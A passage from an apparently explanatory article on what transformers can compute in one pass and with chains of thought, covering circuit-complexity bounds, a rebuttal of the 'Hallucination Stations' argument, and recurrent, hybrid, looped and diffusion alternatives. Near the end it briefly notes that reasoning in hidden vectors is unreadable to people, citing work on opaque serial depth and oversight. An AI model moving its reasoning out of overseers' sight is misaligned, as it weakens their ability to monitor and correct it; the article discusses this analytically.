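A prompt can be this long, since a context of 128,000 tokens has room for 18,600 facts if each takes fewer than seven tokens. Peng and colleagues note that the first list plays almost no part in the argument, which also covers a list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?" if the answer has to appear at the last token.

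Failure begins gently. For random lists, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least

(n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p) / (3n log₂ n)

which is 2.5% for 20,000 entries and 19% for 40,000, and never reaches a third. Less varied lists are easier. If there were only 100 professions, each entry would contain less information, and the same counting argument would apply only above about 40,000 entries.

The theorem still does not bind for Llama 3.1 405B, because the model has 126 layers and the theorem covers one. A second layer removes the obstacle, because the first layer can bring the name of John's mother to the word "John" and the second can use that name to look up her profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not hold for several layers, but they suspect that deeper models have the same weakness. They give anecdotal examples of language models failing on much shorter lists.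 *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports that researchers have linked this limit to hallucination. The arithmetic gives that idea little support, because a limit on one layer with thousands of facts cannot explain why a deep model makes mistakes with a few dozen.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves a more recent theorem with the same form and the same restriction. For a single layer to find the one vertex that a given vertex points to, H × d × p must grow at least in proportion to the number of edges in the graph. The proof does not give the constant of proportionality. If the constant were 1, a layer of Llama's size would fail on graphs with more than about 262,000 edges.

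### Several layers

For deeper networks, the unconditional bounds are far out of reach. The theorem by Chen and colleagues about chains of lookups applies to a decoder with L layers when the prompt length is at least

(H × d × p)^(16^L)

For Llama 3.1 405B, H × d × p is 2^18. With one layer, the bound would take effect only at 2^288 tokens, an impossibly long input, which makes it far weaker than the result of Peng and colleagues. With two layers, it would take effect at 2^4608 tokens, a number with 1,388 digits.

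*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves a similar bound for networks that combine ordinary attention with a variant that needs less computation. The bound guarantees that a hard prompt exists with at most (H × d × p)^(4·16^L) tokens. For a chain of two lookups and a network of Llama's width, that limit is 2^18432 tokens.

These numbers are huge partly because lower bounds are hard to prove. The proofs allow each part of the prompt to send the best possible message of a given length, but a real attention head can send only a weighted average. Peng and colleagues think a weighted average is a very poor way to encode a long list, and that bounds of this kind often vastly overestimate what the network can do. The true point of failure could therefore be much lower than any of the thresholds above.

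### Why spare layers may not be enough

The merging shortcut saves depth but uses more memory. Following the ball only requires remembering its current position, but a network that merges shuffles before the ball's position is known must store what each shuffle does to every cup. For five cups, this takes 7 bits per shuffle. For a system with 1,000 possible states, an arbitrary rule for moving between states takes about 10,000 bits. With about 18,500 states, the rule would fill one of Llama's vectors, which holds 16,384 16-bit numbers.

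Many real tasks have more states than that. Chess, for example, has an astronomical number of possible positions, so a network could merge a long series of moves only if it had a compact way to describe their combined effect. Merrill and Sabharwal face the same difficulty with matrices. Their method multiplies a long sequence of matrices from a fixed set, but they leave open whether networks of logarithmic depth can do the same with matrices of arbitrary integers.

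A language model also can't devote all its layers to one task. It has to recognise that "swap the first and third cups" describes a shuffle, combine several tokens into one rearrangement, and prepare an answer in the right format. The number of shuffles it can track grows exponentially with the number of layers left over, so using layers for other work quickly shrinks the apparent margin. By the formula above, 126 layers are enough for about a billion shuffles. If other work takes half of them, the remaining 63 are enough for only 16,384, and if it takes three-quarters, the remaining 31 are enough for only 64.

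Finally, training may not make full use of a network's layers. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that practical transformers fall far short of what their architecture can represent. The cup experiments are encouraging, since trained networks of up to 24 layers did better than the construction guarantees. But those networks had 100 million examples of a single task, with the correct answer supplied after every shuffle, which is far more practice and feedback on one task than ordinary text provides.

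### Is "constant time" an empty phrase?

People in online discussions often say that a single pass takes constant time. They mean that, for a given model and maximum prompt length, the amount of computation has a fixed ceiling and does not depend on how hard the next token is to predict. Some readers object that any program takes constant time if its inputs have a maximum length and the constant can be arbitrarily large, so the description seems uninformative about what the model can do.

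Defenders of the phrase accept that the constant is large, but they think it is small enough to be informative. Even a quadrillion operations is a modest amount of work for a modern AI chip. They also point out that when GPT-3 was asked to multiply two seven- or eight-digit numbers in one pass, it tended to produce a number of about the right size with the wrong digits. They think anything a model does in one pass must be computationally easy, and they find it surprising how much of intelligence falls into that category.

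Both sides have a point, because a pass has a large fixed number of operations but a small fixed number of layers. Llama 3.1 405B performs roughly two operations per weight, or about 800 billion operations for each token, so a limit on total work at that level excludes very little. But those operations are arranged in only 126 layers, which is few for any task whose steps must follow one another. Merging lets 126 layers handle large instances of the cups problem, but no comparable trick is known for Horn satisfiability.

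The table applies each bound to a network with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B.

| Bound on a single pass | Size at which it binds | Do current systems reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Five cups, any fixed number of layers (if TC0 differs from NC1) | Nobody knows; 126 layers are enough for about a billion shuffles | No known case |
| Horn satisfiability, any fixed number of layers (if TC0 differs from P) | Nobody knows; no general shortcut is available | Possibly, but without proof |
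| Composing two functions, one layer | About 18,600 entries | Prompts do, but the models have many layers |
| Finding the next vertex in a graph, one layer | In proportion to H × d × p; about 262,000 edges if the constant is 1 | Only a one-layer model could |
| Chain of two lookups, two layers | 2^4608 tokens | No |

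## Does writing out intermediate steps remove the limit?

The bounds on a fixed stack of layers apply to a single pass. When a model writes a chain of thought, each token becomes input to the next pass, so later passes can continue a computation that earlier ones began.

### One token per shuffle

Suppose the ball starts in place 2 and the prompt lists three shuffles. The first swaps places 2 and 5. The second moves every cup one place to the right, with the cup in place 5 going to place 1. The third swaps places 1 and 4. A model that writes the ball's position after each shuffle produces "5, 1, 4". To write the 4, the model needs only the previous token and the third shuffle. A million shuffles would make the chain longer, but each step would be just as simple.

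Writing out an intermediate result lets a transformer run it through all its layers again. At each token position, layer 10 can draw only on the layer 9 vectors from that position and earlier ones. A result that first appears at the top layer can reach further layers only as the token that the software appends to the text, which enters the next pass at the bottom layer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero.

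If Llama 3.1 405B writes 1,000 tokens, its computation can run through 126,000 layers in a row instead of 126. The link between passes is only one token, which holds less than 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. That is enough to record the ball's position, which takes three bits.

Li and colleagues trained shallow transformers on the five-cup problem in three ways. One group gave only the final answer. Another wrote the combined effect of the shuffles so far after each shuffle and read it back. The third also had to output these intermediate results, but the results did not return as input. The third group served as a control, because a chain also gives a network more information to learn from. Only the networks that read their results back did well. Without a chain, accuracy was mostly about 20%, which is what guessing among five cups would give. (The deeper networks in the earlier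 cup experiments, with up to 24 layers, did manage lists of a few hundred shuffles without a chain.)

### What more steps add

How much a chain of intermediate steps adds depends on its length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) compares chains whose length grows logarithmically, linearly, and polynomially with the length of the input.

**Logarithmic chains** add almost nothing to what a transformer can compute. Li and colleagues explain why with a counting argument. Suppose the input has a million tokens and the chain has 20 tokens, each a 0 or a 1. There are only about a million possible chains, so a circuit can test them all in parallel. It checks whether the network would have written each token after the ones before it, and takes the answer from the one chain that passes. The circuit becomes about a million times larger but only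 slightly deeper. Transformers with log precision and chains this short therefore stay inside TC0, at least with fixed-point numbers, and they still can't solve the cups problem if TC0 differs from NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved a looser bound, the class L, and reported that they knew of no concrete reasoning problem that a logarithmic chain would help solve.

**Linear chains** are enough for every regular language, including the cup game. Merrill and Sabharwal prove this with a network that simulates a finite automaton, the kind of fixed-memory machine that recognises these languages. The network writes the automaton's state after each symbol and needs n + 1 steps for an input of n symbols.

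The hard part is finding the right shuffle in the prompt. An attention head that gives equal weight to all tokens so far can produce a fraction such as 1/i at position i, but fractions with different denominators are hard to compare. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by turning a number x into the vector (x, 1, −x, −1) and scaling it to length 1. Scaling removes any common denominator, so (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) gives the same result. Two such vectors have a dot product of 1 if their numbers are equal and less than 1 otherwise, so attention can pick out the match.

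But the margin is small. The dot product is 0.997 for 3 and 4, but for 1,000 and 1,001 it falls short of 1 by 5 × 10⁻¹³. Distinguishing that value from 1 takes about 40 bits. Log precision allows for that, because it permits any fixed multiple of log n bits, but 16-bit arithmetic doesn't.

**Polynomial chains** let a transformer solve exactly the problems in P. It can solve them by simulating a Turing machine, which has a tape of symbols and a head that reads one cell, overwrites it, and moves one cell left or right. The whole tape wouldn't fit in a token, so each token records only the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote, and the direction the head moved.

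Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how the network recovers the symbol under the head. It adds up all past moves to get the head's current position, finds the most recent step at which the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote at that step. For example, suppose the machine writes A in cell 0 and moves right, writes B in cell 1 and moves right, then writes C in cell 2 and moves left. The head is now back at cell 1, so the network looks up the machine's last write there and recovers B.

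Simulating each step of the Turing machine takes one token, so a computation of n³ steps takes about n³ tokens. Horn satisfiability, which no transformer is known to solve in a single pass, is in P, so a chain of polynomial length can solve it. Such a chain cannot solve anything outside P, because an ordinary computer can run a transformer through a polynomial number of passes in polynomial time.

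These proofs use an idealised transformer with average-hard attention and a slightly unusual form of normalisation. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with softmax attention and log precision can also simulate any Turing machine if the chain has no length limit. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that none of this shows that training would lead a model to write such chains.

Li and colleagues simulate a circuit instead, with one token for each gate. Each position's encoding gives the type of the next gate and the locations of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two values, the feed-forward network computes the gate, and the output bit becomes the next token. A chain of T tokens can therefore evaluate any circuit with T gates, even if the network's numbers have a constant number of bits. But the position encodings contain the circuit, so each input length may need a different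 network. The resulting class, P/poly, is larger than P because no single rule has to generate all the circuits. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem is closer to a real model because it uses the same weights for every prompt.

| Tokens before the answer | What the transformer can solve | What the network simulates |
|---|---|---|
| About log n | Only problems in TC0 | Nothing new |
| About n | Every regular language, and at most what an ordinary computer can do in roughly n² steps | A finite automaton |
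| Polynomial in n | Exactly P | A Turing machine |
| Polynomial in n, with a separate network for each input length | Exactly P/poly | A circuit, one gate per token |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can solve | A Turing machine |

Some transformers gain nothing from reading their own output. The encoder–decoder networks without position encodings that Ahvonen and colleagues studied can count each token only up to a fixed maximum, even with a chain. If such a network never stops writing, it eventually repeats the same sequence of tokens forever, such as "5, 1, 4". A chain works as memory only if the network can track its position in the chain. Merrill and Sabharwal's network does this with log precision, and Li and colleagues' network does it with position encodings.

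### How short a chain can be

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proved that hard-attention transformers often can't compress a long chain of thought into a few tokens. Such compression would save a great deal of computation.

Their proof extends Hahn's adversary argument. The adversary first fixes part of the input so that each vector in the network depends on only a few of the remaining bits. Each token in the chain then also depends on only a few bits, and the adversary can determine the token by fixing them. If this takes 50 bits per token, a chain of 100 tokens takes at most 5,000. In a string of a million bits, the adversary could determine the whole chain, including the final answer, and still leave most of the string free. Flipping one free bit would change the parity but not the answer. A chain for parity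 must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the string.

| Task | Minimum growth of the chain | Chain known to work |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | N (the parity so far, after each bit) |
| Middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers | N | N log N (the whole product, with a Fourier transform) |
| Median of N numbers | N | N (the lower half of the numbers, in order) |
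| Whether a path links two vertices in a graph | Edges × log(vertices) | Edges × log(vertices) (breadth-first search) |

A hard-attention transformer can recognise a regular language without a chain of thought if the language is in AC0. Otherwise, it needs a chain whose length grows linearly with the input. The cup game is outside AC0, so writing one position per shuffle is optimal up to a constant factor. That factor depends on the number of layers and heads, so the theorem gives the chain's rate of growth but not the minimum number of tokens a particular model needs.

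A better algorithm can still save many tokens. Ignoring constant factors, long multiplication takes about a million steps for two 1,000-digit numbers, while the Fourier method takes about 10,000.

Because these theorems cover only hard attention, they don't show that ordinary transformers need chains of this length. A three-layer transformer with softmax attention can compute parity without a chain. But when Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and let them write only every k-th running parity, the networks succeeded only when k was about 3 or less. The chain could therefore be somewhat shorter than the input, but not much shorter. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini also wrote chains that grew at least in proportion to the input. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether transformers with softmax attention can learn to use much shorter chains.

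The tokens also need to contain the intermediate results. Amiri and colleagues considered chains made only of dots, which give the network more positions to compute with but carry no results from one pass to the next. They proved that a hard-attention transformer would need more than any polynomial number of dots to compute parity. Dots also failed to help in their experiments. This fits an older experiment that Li and colleagues cite, in which a prompted model did no better with a row of dots than when it answered directly. (The blank tokens in padded transformers have the same limitation, since they make the computation wider without making it deeper.)

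### One long chain or many short ones

Software can also divide its tokens among many short chains and take a majority vote among their answers. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with a single long chain on a graph problem. The input lists the edges of a graph with two separate parts, and the model must say which of two target vertices is in the same part as a given starting vertex.

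If some problems in L lie outside TC0, then there is a problem that a single chain of polynomially many intermediate steps can solve, but on which a majority vote among polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than a coin toss. Each constant-length chain stays in TC0, and so does the vote, because TC0 circuits have majority gates that can count the answers. Voting therefore makes the computation wider without adding the depth the problem requires.

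Chains of constant length are an extreme case. To compare longer ones, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simplified model in which an algorithm can get information about a graph only by querying one vertex at a time for its neighbours. In one version, it can query only the starting vertex and vertices it has already found. They study graphs shaped like a string of bridges, where a short path and a path twice as long connect each junction to the next. The algorithm can't distinguish the two paths until it has followed them.

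For example, with 100 junctions, short paths of 10 edges and long paths of 20, the shortest route has about 1,000 edges. By their theorem, an algorithm that makes at most 1,050 queries is right at most 50.12% of the time, because it would have to guess correctly at nearly every junction. An algorithm that makes 2,600 queries can be right at least 98.9% of the time. Reaching even 67% by majority vote among the shorter runs would take at least about 34,000 independent runs, or about 36 million queries in all. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

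This exponential gap is a theorem about the query model. It carries over to transformers only if a chain explores a graph one neighbourhood at a time, and Mirtaheri and colleagues give heuristic arguments that it does. They also found settings, both in a small transformer trained for the task and in a 32-billion-weight reasoning model, where making up for a slightly shorter chain took many more parallel attempts.

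### What a long chain costs

Each new token attends to everything before it. For a prompt of n tokens and a chain of T tokens, each attention head therefore computes

nT + T(T + 1)/2

scores in each layer. The second term means that doubling a long chain roughly quadruples this part of the work.

In Llama 3.1 405B, computing one attention score and scaling a vector by it takes about 512 operations, so each pair of tokens requires about 8.3 million operations across all heads and layers. The calculations that use the model's weights take about 810 billion operations per token, regardless of the text's length.

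| Chain after a 1,000-token prompt | Scores per head in each layer | Operations on scores, whole model | Operations with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1.5 million | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 8.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10,000 tokens | 60 million | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ | 8.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100,000 tokens | 5.1 billion | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ | 8.1 × 10¹⁶ |

In short chains, attention scores account for a small part of the compute. Once the text is about 98,000 tokens long, they take more compute per new token than the weights do. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that long chains therefore use more compute per token than short parallel ones. The difference is modest at these lengths, though. One chain of 100,000 tokens uses about 1.5 times as much compute as 100 chains of 1,000 tokens, and it allows 100 times as many sequential steps.

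The method uses far more computation than simple tasks need. If a prompt listed a million shuffles and the model wrote a million positions, each attention head would compute about 1.5 trillion scores in each layer, while an ordinary program would need about a million lookups.

*Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* makes a similar point with an imaginary industry that sorts lists by insertion sort, a method whose running time grows with the square of the list's length. Sceptics keep naming lists they say are too long to sort, and the companies keep sorting them. The sceptics are wrong about what is possible, but the growing amount of computation required could still halt progress.

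### Memory and code outside the model

The theorems about long chains assume that the model can always access the whole chain. Real models have a maximum context, and a chain that exceeds it loses its earlier steps. External memory removes this restriction because the model can save text to a file and read it back later. Merrill and Sabharwal mention an earlier proof by Dale Schuurmans that used external memory to simulate a Turing machine.

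External memory can also reduce the computation a chain needs. Software could give the model 1,000 shuffles at a time, along with the ball's position at the end of the previous batch. Each batch would need about 1.5 million scores per head in each layer for the chain, so a million shuffles would need 1.5 billion instead of 1.5 trillion. This works for the cups because only the ball's position has to pass from one batch to the next. The reduction would be smaller for a task that had to carry more information between batches.

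Code execution reduces the token count much more. A program that follows the ball is a few lines long, whether the list has ten shuffles or ten million. The model writes the program once and an ordinary processor runs it, so the number of tokens depends on the length of the program instead of the number of steps it takes. If the list is in a file, the model doesn't have to read it. Amiri and colleagues mention tools as a possible way around their lower bounds for this reason.

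The model still has to write a correct program, and some tasks have no short program that works. Code execution also does not help with problems that are hard for every computer.

### The "Hallucination Stations" argument

Sikka and Sikka (2025) are much more pessimistic. In *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, they claim that language models, and AI agents built on them, cannot carry out tasks above a fairly low level of complexity or check whether others have carried them out correctly. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of SAP, told WIRED of agents, "There is no way they can be reliable." The paper attracted wide coverage in January 2026 after WIRED featured it, though Futurism noted that it had not gone through peer review.

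A model does a fixed amount of computation for a given prompt length. Sikka and Sikka estimate this at about N²d operations for N tokens, where d is the length of the model's vectors. They measured 109,243,372,873 operations for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on any 17-token prompt, whether it asks about renewable energy or a quadratic equation. They reason that if a task needs more operations than the model performs, the model can't have carried it out.

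They state in Theorem 1 that a language model or agent will "unavoidably hallucinate" when given a prompt of N tokens that contains a task of complexity "O(n³) or higher", where n is less than N. They count even a correct answer as a hallucination if the model did not actually carry out the task.

The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. The theorem shows that computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. For example, some problems take more than n² steps on every machine of a given type but can be solved in n³ steps. Sikka and Sikka conclude that models will fail at every task that needs more than N²d operations. Their examples include listing all strings of a given length, multiplying matrices, and verifying that a route through 20 cities is the shortest.

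The main problem with the argument is that it counts only the work in one pass. The measured total covers reading the prompt once, since it comes to 6.4 billion operations per prompt token, or about two for each of the model's roughly 3.2 billion weights. A 500-token answer would add about 3.2 trillion operations, roughly 30 times the measured total. Sikka and Sikka describe how a model generates its output one token at a time, but they compare the work the whole task requires with the work the model does for a single token. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem contradicts their conclusion, since it shows that a transformer with a chain of thought of polynomial length can solve every problem in P, including those that take n³ steps.

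The time hierarchy theorem also can't show that any of the named tasks is hard. Its proof constructs an artificial problem that no faster program can solve, and doesn't establish how hard familiar problems are. Showing that a task is hard requires proving that every method for it is slow, but "O(n³)" only sets an upper limit on the time a method takes. Adding up a list of numbers is also O(n³).

Matrix multiplication, for example, fits within the limit Sikka and Sikka give, even by the textbook method, which takes about n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. The matrices contain 2n² numbers, so the prompt has at least 2n² tokens, and by Sikka and Sikka's formula a single pass performs at least 4n⁴d operations, which is more than n³. Faster methods exist, and nobody has proved that the task needs much more than n² steps. The TC0 bounds don't rule the task out for one pass either, because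 constant-depth circuits can perform the multiplications and sums it requires. Sikka and Sikka say that models will fail when the matrices' dimensions exceed the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000, such a prompt would need about 20 billion numbers.

Listing all strings of a given length takes exponential time because the list is exponentially long. But the model also runs more passes for each string it writes. There are 1,024 strings of ten symbols over a two-letter alphabet, and writing them out takes about 10,000 tokens, which is feasible for a response. The number of strings can be calculated as 2¹⁰ without listing them, though Sikka and Sikka say that finding it is as impossible as listing them.

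In their travelling-salesman example, Sikka and Sikka confuse two kinds of checking. Verifying that a 20-city route is within a given length takes 20 additions and a comparison. Proving that no shorter route exists is much harder. They say this requires comparing about 10¹⁷ routes, but that is how many the most naive method compares. A standard exact method stores the best way to visit each subset of cities and needs about n²2ⁿ steps. For 20 cities this is about 420 million steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The number of steps still grows exponentially, so this method would also be impractical for a few hundred cities.

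Sikka and Sikka infer from this example that one agent generally can't verify another's work on a task of cubic complexity, because verification would take just as long. Matrix multiplication is again a counterexample. To check whether AB = C, an agent can pick a random vector r of zeros and ones, then compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications. If C is wrong, each test catches the error with probability at least one half, so the chance that 20 independent tests all miss it is less than one in a million.

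Sikka and Sikka consider reasoning models, which write many tokens before they answer. Their intuition is that such models don't escape the limit, and they say they intend to analyse the question more rigorously. One reason they give is that each token still comes from the same limited operation, while a single step of the task may need more computation. But the Turing machine construction splits any polynomial-time computation into steps small enough for one pass. Their other reason is that the models write far fewer reasoning tokens than many complex tasks require. This argument is much better, but it concerns the length of the chain and doesn't support Theorem 1.

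They also concede that several language models working together can do more than one, which is hard to reconcile with the theorem. If one model can continue from text that another has written, it can also continue from its own, as it does at every token of a chain. Vishal Sikka went further in comments to WIRED, saying that the paper is about a "pure LLM" and that people can build components around a model to overcome its limits. Many current agents already have one such component, code execution.

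### What a token budget rules out

A narrower version of the theorem is correct. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that an ordinary computer can simulate a transformer with a linear chain in about n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The time hierarchy theorem then implies that some problem can be solved by a computer in n³ steps but not by any transformer with a linear chain at every input length. The same holds for any fixed polynomial limit on the chain, with a larger exponent. This result needs no unproven assumption, but it doesn't identify a practical task that these transformers can't do.

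A token budget also sets a numerical limit on what a particular model can compute. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a chain of 100,000, Llama 3.1 405B performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations and runs at most about 12.6 million layers in sequence. Without tools, it can't carry out any method that needs more operations or more sequential layers than this. The useful limit is far lower if the chain simulates a program step by step, because each step then takes a whole token, which requires more than 800 billion operations.

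How much a larger token budget helps depends on the task. If the chain grows with n², ten times as many tokens allow inputs about three times as long. If the chain grows exponentially, the gain is much smaller. With 100,000 tokens, a model can list every string of up to 12 symbols over a two-letter alphabet, at one token per symbol. A million tokens extend this to 15 symbols, and ten million to 18.

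## Would a different architecture escape the limit?

A chain of thought adds serial steps by running a shallow network many times. Several other designs do more serial work within each pass, but most of them are slower to train on large amounts of text.

### Parallel training and serial power

When a transformer trains on a document, the software already has the full text. The network can predict token 500 from the first 499 while it predicts every other token, because no position depends on another position's result from the same layer. Training on a million tokens therefore takes no more layers in sequence than training on ten. This makes it practical to train on trillions of tokens with chips that do many operations at once, but also keeps the computation shallow.

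Merrill and Sabharwal named this the **parallelism tradeoff**. They suggested that any architecture as easy to parallelise as the transformer will have similar limits, but called the idea speculative. They also suggested that such limits might help learning by narrowing the range of functions training has to search, though they had no evidence for this.

Written chains of thought partly avoid the tradeoff. If the training text already contains the intermediate steps, the model can learn them all in parallel and only has to work serially when it answers. This advantage disappears when the model has to generate its own chains during training.

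A different architecture could also do more within a single pass. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Olmo Hybrid* that nobody could efficiently parallelise a network that could solve every problem in P in one pass, unless P equals NC. But a network can go beyond TC0 without solving all of P. A TC0 circuit can sum a million numbers in a few steps, but real gates have few inputs, so a chip needs about 20 rounds of pairwise addition. Attention already takes logarithmic time on real hardware for this reason. Another architecture could use the same time to solve harder problems, such as the five cups.

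### Recurrent networks

A classical recurrent neural network (RNN) reads one token at a time and keeps a vector called its state. At each token it computes

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

where x_t is the new token's vector, h is the state and f is a nonlinear function. The cup game suits this design well, because the state can hold the ball's position.

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) matches several kinds of RNN to complexity classes. With log precision, nonlinear RNNs stay within L but can solve some of its hardest problems. If the number of bits can grow polynomially with the input, they can solve P-complete problems. In experiments on a version of graph connectivity that is complete for L, only the nonlinear RNNs did well.

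The drawback of a recurrent neural network (RNN) is that its state after token 500 depends on its state after token 499, so the obvious way to process a million tokens takes a million sequential steps. Another method could parallelise a log-precision RNN to a depth of about (log n)², where n is the number of tokens. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, that is 256 to 400, compared with 16 to 20 for log n.

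**Linear RNNs** reduce this cost by restricting the update to

S_t = A_t S_{t−1} + b_t

where A_t is a matrix and b_t is a term to add, both computed from the current token. Two updates in a row give

S_2 = (A_2 A_1) S_0 + (A_2 b_1 + b_2)

which is again one multiplication and one addition. Hardware can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, just as it can merge shuffles, and needs 20 rounds for a million tokens. Nonlinear updates generally have no compact combined form.

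What a linear RNN can compute depends on its matrices. The state-space models S4 and Mamba are well-known linear RNNs with restricted matrices. S4 uses the same matrix for every token. Mamba's matrices are diagonal, so an update multiplies each number in the state by its own factor. *The Illusion of State* (2024) proved that both stay in TC0, as Merrill, Li and colleagues recount. Both models carry a state from one token to the next, but if TC0 differs from NC1, they can't track the five cups through sequences of every length.

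Diagonal matrices have trouble with shuffles because their product is the same in any order, while the result of a series of shuffles can depend on the order. If a ball starts in place 1, swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 moves it to place 3. The same swaps in the opposite order move it to place 2. The added terms and the other layers carry some information about order, but not enough for the general problem.

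DeltaNet, a later linear RNN, multiplies its state by the matrix I − βkkᵀ, where I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged and k is a vector of length 1. Suppose the state (1, 0) represents a ball under the first of two cups, and k is (1, −1)/√2. With β = 1, the update produces (½, ½), which no longer shows which cup holds the ball. With β = 2, the update swaps the two entries and produces (0, 1). The original design kept β between 0 and 1, and Grazzi and co-workers raised the upper limit to 2. This change is called the negative-eigenvalue extension because it lets an update reverse the sign of part of the state.

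| Architecture | What one pass can decide | Growth of depth with two-input gates | Depth for a million tokens, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, S4, Mamba | Only problems in TC0 | log n | 20 |
| Linear RNN with permutation-diagonal matrices | Only problems in NC1, including NC1-complete ones | log n | 20 |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | Only problems in PNC1, including PNC1-complete ones | Slightly more than log n | About 60 |
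| Nonlinear RNN, log precision | Only problems in L, including L-complete ones | (log n)² | 400 |
| Nonlinear RNN, polynomial precision | Only problems in P, including P-complete ones | Faster than any power of log n, unless P equals NC | No general shortcut known |

PNC1 lies between NC1 and L. Its circuits have logarithmic depth, but they add and multiply whole numbers instead of single bits, then check whether the result is positive. One of its complete problems is multiplying a long sequence of matrices. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues found in experiments that nonlinear RNNs and linear RNNs of the DeltaNet type learned this task, but transformers and Mamba did not.

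### Limited memory and hybrid networks

The state of an RNN has a fixed size, which saves memory but makes it hard to look up details from a long text. An attention layer keeps vectors for every earlier token. Merrill, Li and colleagues estimate that in a model with 7 billion weights, these vectors take up 512 MiB per layer for a text of about 32,000 tokens, while a recurrent layer needs about 1 MiB. They also trained a small linear RNN to retrieve one bit from a list. Its accuracy was 83% for lists of 64 bits and 68% for lists of 128, compared with 50% for guessing.

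Hybrid networks, which mix recurrent and attention layers, can also solve problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone. Suppose each of the five cups covers a slip with a line number on it. After the shuffles, the player reads the slip under the first cup and looks up that line in a long list. A transformer can't follow the slips through arbitrarily many shuffles (if TC0 differs from NC1), and an RNN can't store an arbitrarily long list. A hybrid can use recurrent layers to find the right slip and attention to look up the line.

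Small trained networks behaved as predicted. The hybrid stayed almost perfect at every length tested, while the transformer and the pure RNN got worse as the task grew. The hybrid needed the negative-eigenvalue extension, without which its accuracy fell to 57% at 128 shuffles.

Blank padding tokens increase the difference between transformers and hybrids. A padded transformer stays in TC0, but a padded hybrid can solve every problem in NC1. The hybrid's attention layers use Barrington's theorem to translate the problem into a list of permutations, and its recurrent layers apply them in order.

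### Loops and reasoning in hidden vectors

A looped transformer runs the text through the same block of layers several times before producing an output, as in the logarithmic-depth construction for the cups. It can go beyond TC0 only if the number of loops grows with the input. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) lists repeated layers alongside RNNs and chains of thought as ways to solve serial problems.

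Looping adds no weights, but ten loops take about ten times the computation of one. The loops also have to run in order during training, though each can still process all positions at once.

Another approach keeps the chain of thought but replaces its words with vectors. Coconut (Hao et al., 2024) feeds the network's internal vector back in as the next input. Full-bandwidth transformers (Wang et al., 2026) pass vectors between steps alongside ordinary tokens. In a network the size of Llama 3.1 405B, one vector can hold about 262,000 bits, while a token holds fewer than 17.

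With polynomially many steps, a model that reasons in vectors can't solve a larger class of problems than one that reasons in words, which can already solve every problem in P. It might need fewer steps, though, because a result that takes hundreds of tokens to write out could fit in one vector, if the network learned to store and read it reliably.

The cost comes in training. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, note that in ordinary language models the training signal never passes back through a sampled token to the pass that produced it. Each pass can therefore treat earlier tokens as fixed text. Hidden vectors don't exist until the network computes them, so training has to produce them in order and send corrections back through the whole sequence, as with a classical RNN. (People also can't read them, which matters for oversight.)

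Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the computation graphs of its frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. If so, these models do not use hidden recurrence over long texts.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models start from noise or blanks and refine the whole output over many steps. Liu and colleagues proved that these steps often don't make the computation serial, though they appear to. If each step uses a network in TC0, and the model solves a problem with high probability given unlimited steps, then the problem is also in TC0.

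The proof relies on how quickly diffusion converges. After T steps, the error is at most proportional to d/T, where d measures the complexity of the output. If d is fixed, a constant number of steps gets close enough to the final answer, and because each step is shallow, the whole computation is too. Liu and colleagues cite experiments consistent with this, including one in which a language model performed about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

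The theorem doesn't cover outputs whose complexity grows with the problem, so a diffusion model that writes a long chain of thought could escape it.

*LED* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2026) compares two kinds of diffusion language model. Masked models fill in blanks and never change a token once it is filled in. They stay in TC0 when the blocks have constant size and the number of steps is proportional to log n. Uniform models can rewrite tokens repeatedly, and they can solve every problem in NC1 by revising a constant-size workspace polynomially many times.

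The comparison makes rewriting look more powerful than it is, because the second theorem allows far more steps than the first. An ordinary chain of thought with the same number of steps can do at least as much as one with rewriting, so the advantage of rewriting is that it uses less space.

Rewriting also makes training harder, because the model has to learn when to change a token as well as what to change it to. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a rewritable draft to a masked model. The draft raised average scores across eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science by 11.4 points for one 7-billion-weight model and 7.7 points for an 8-billion-weight one. The method uses extra computation at each step, so these gains don't show that greater expressive power is more efficient.

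### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

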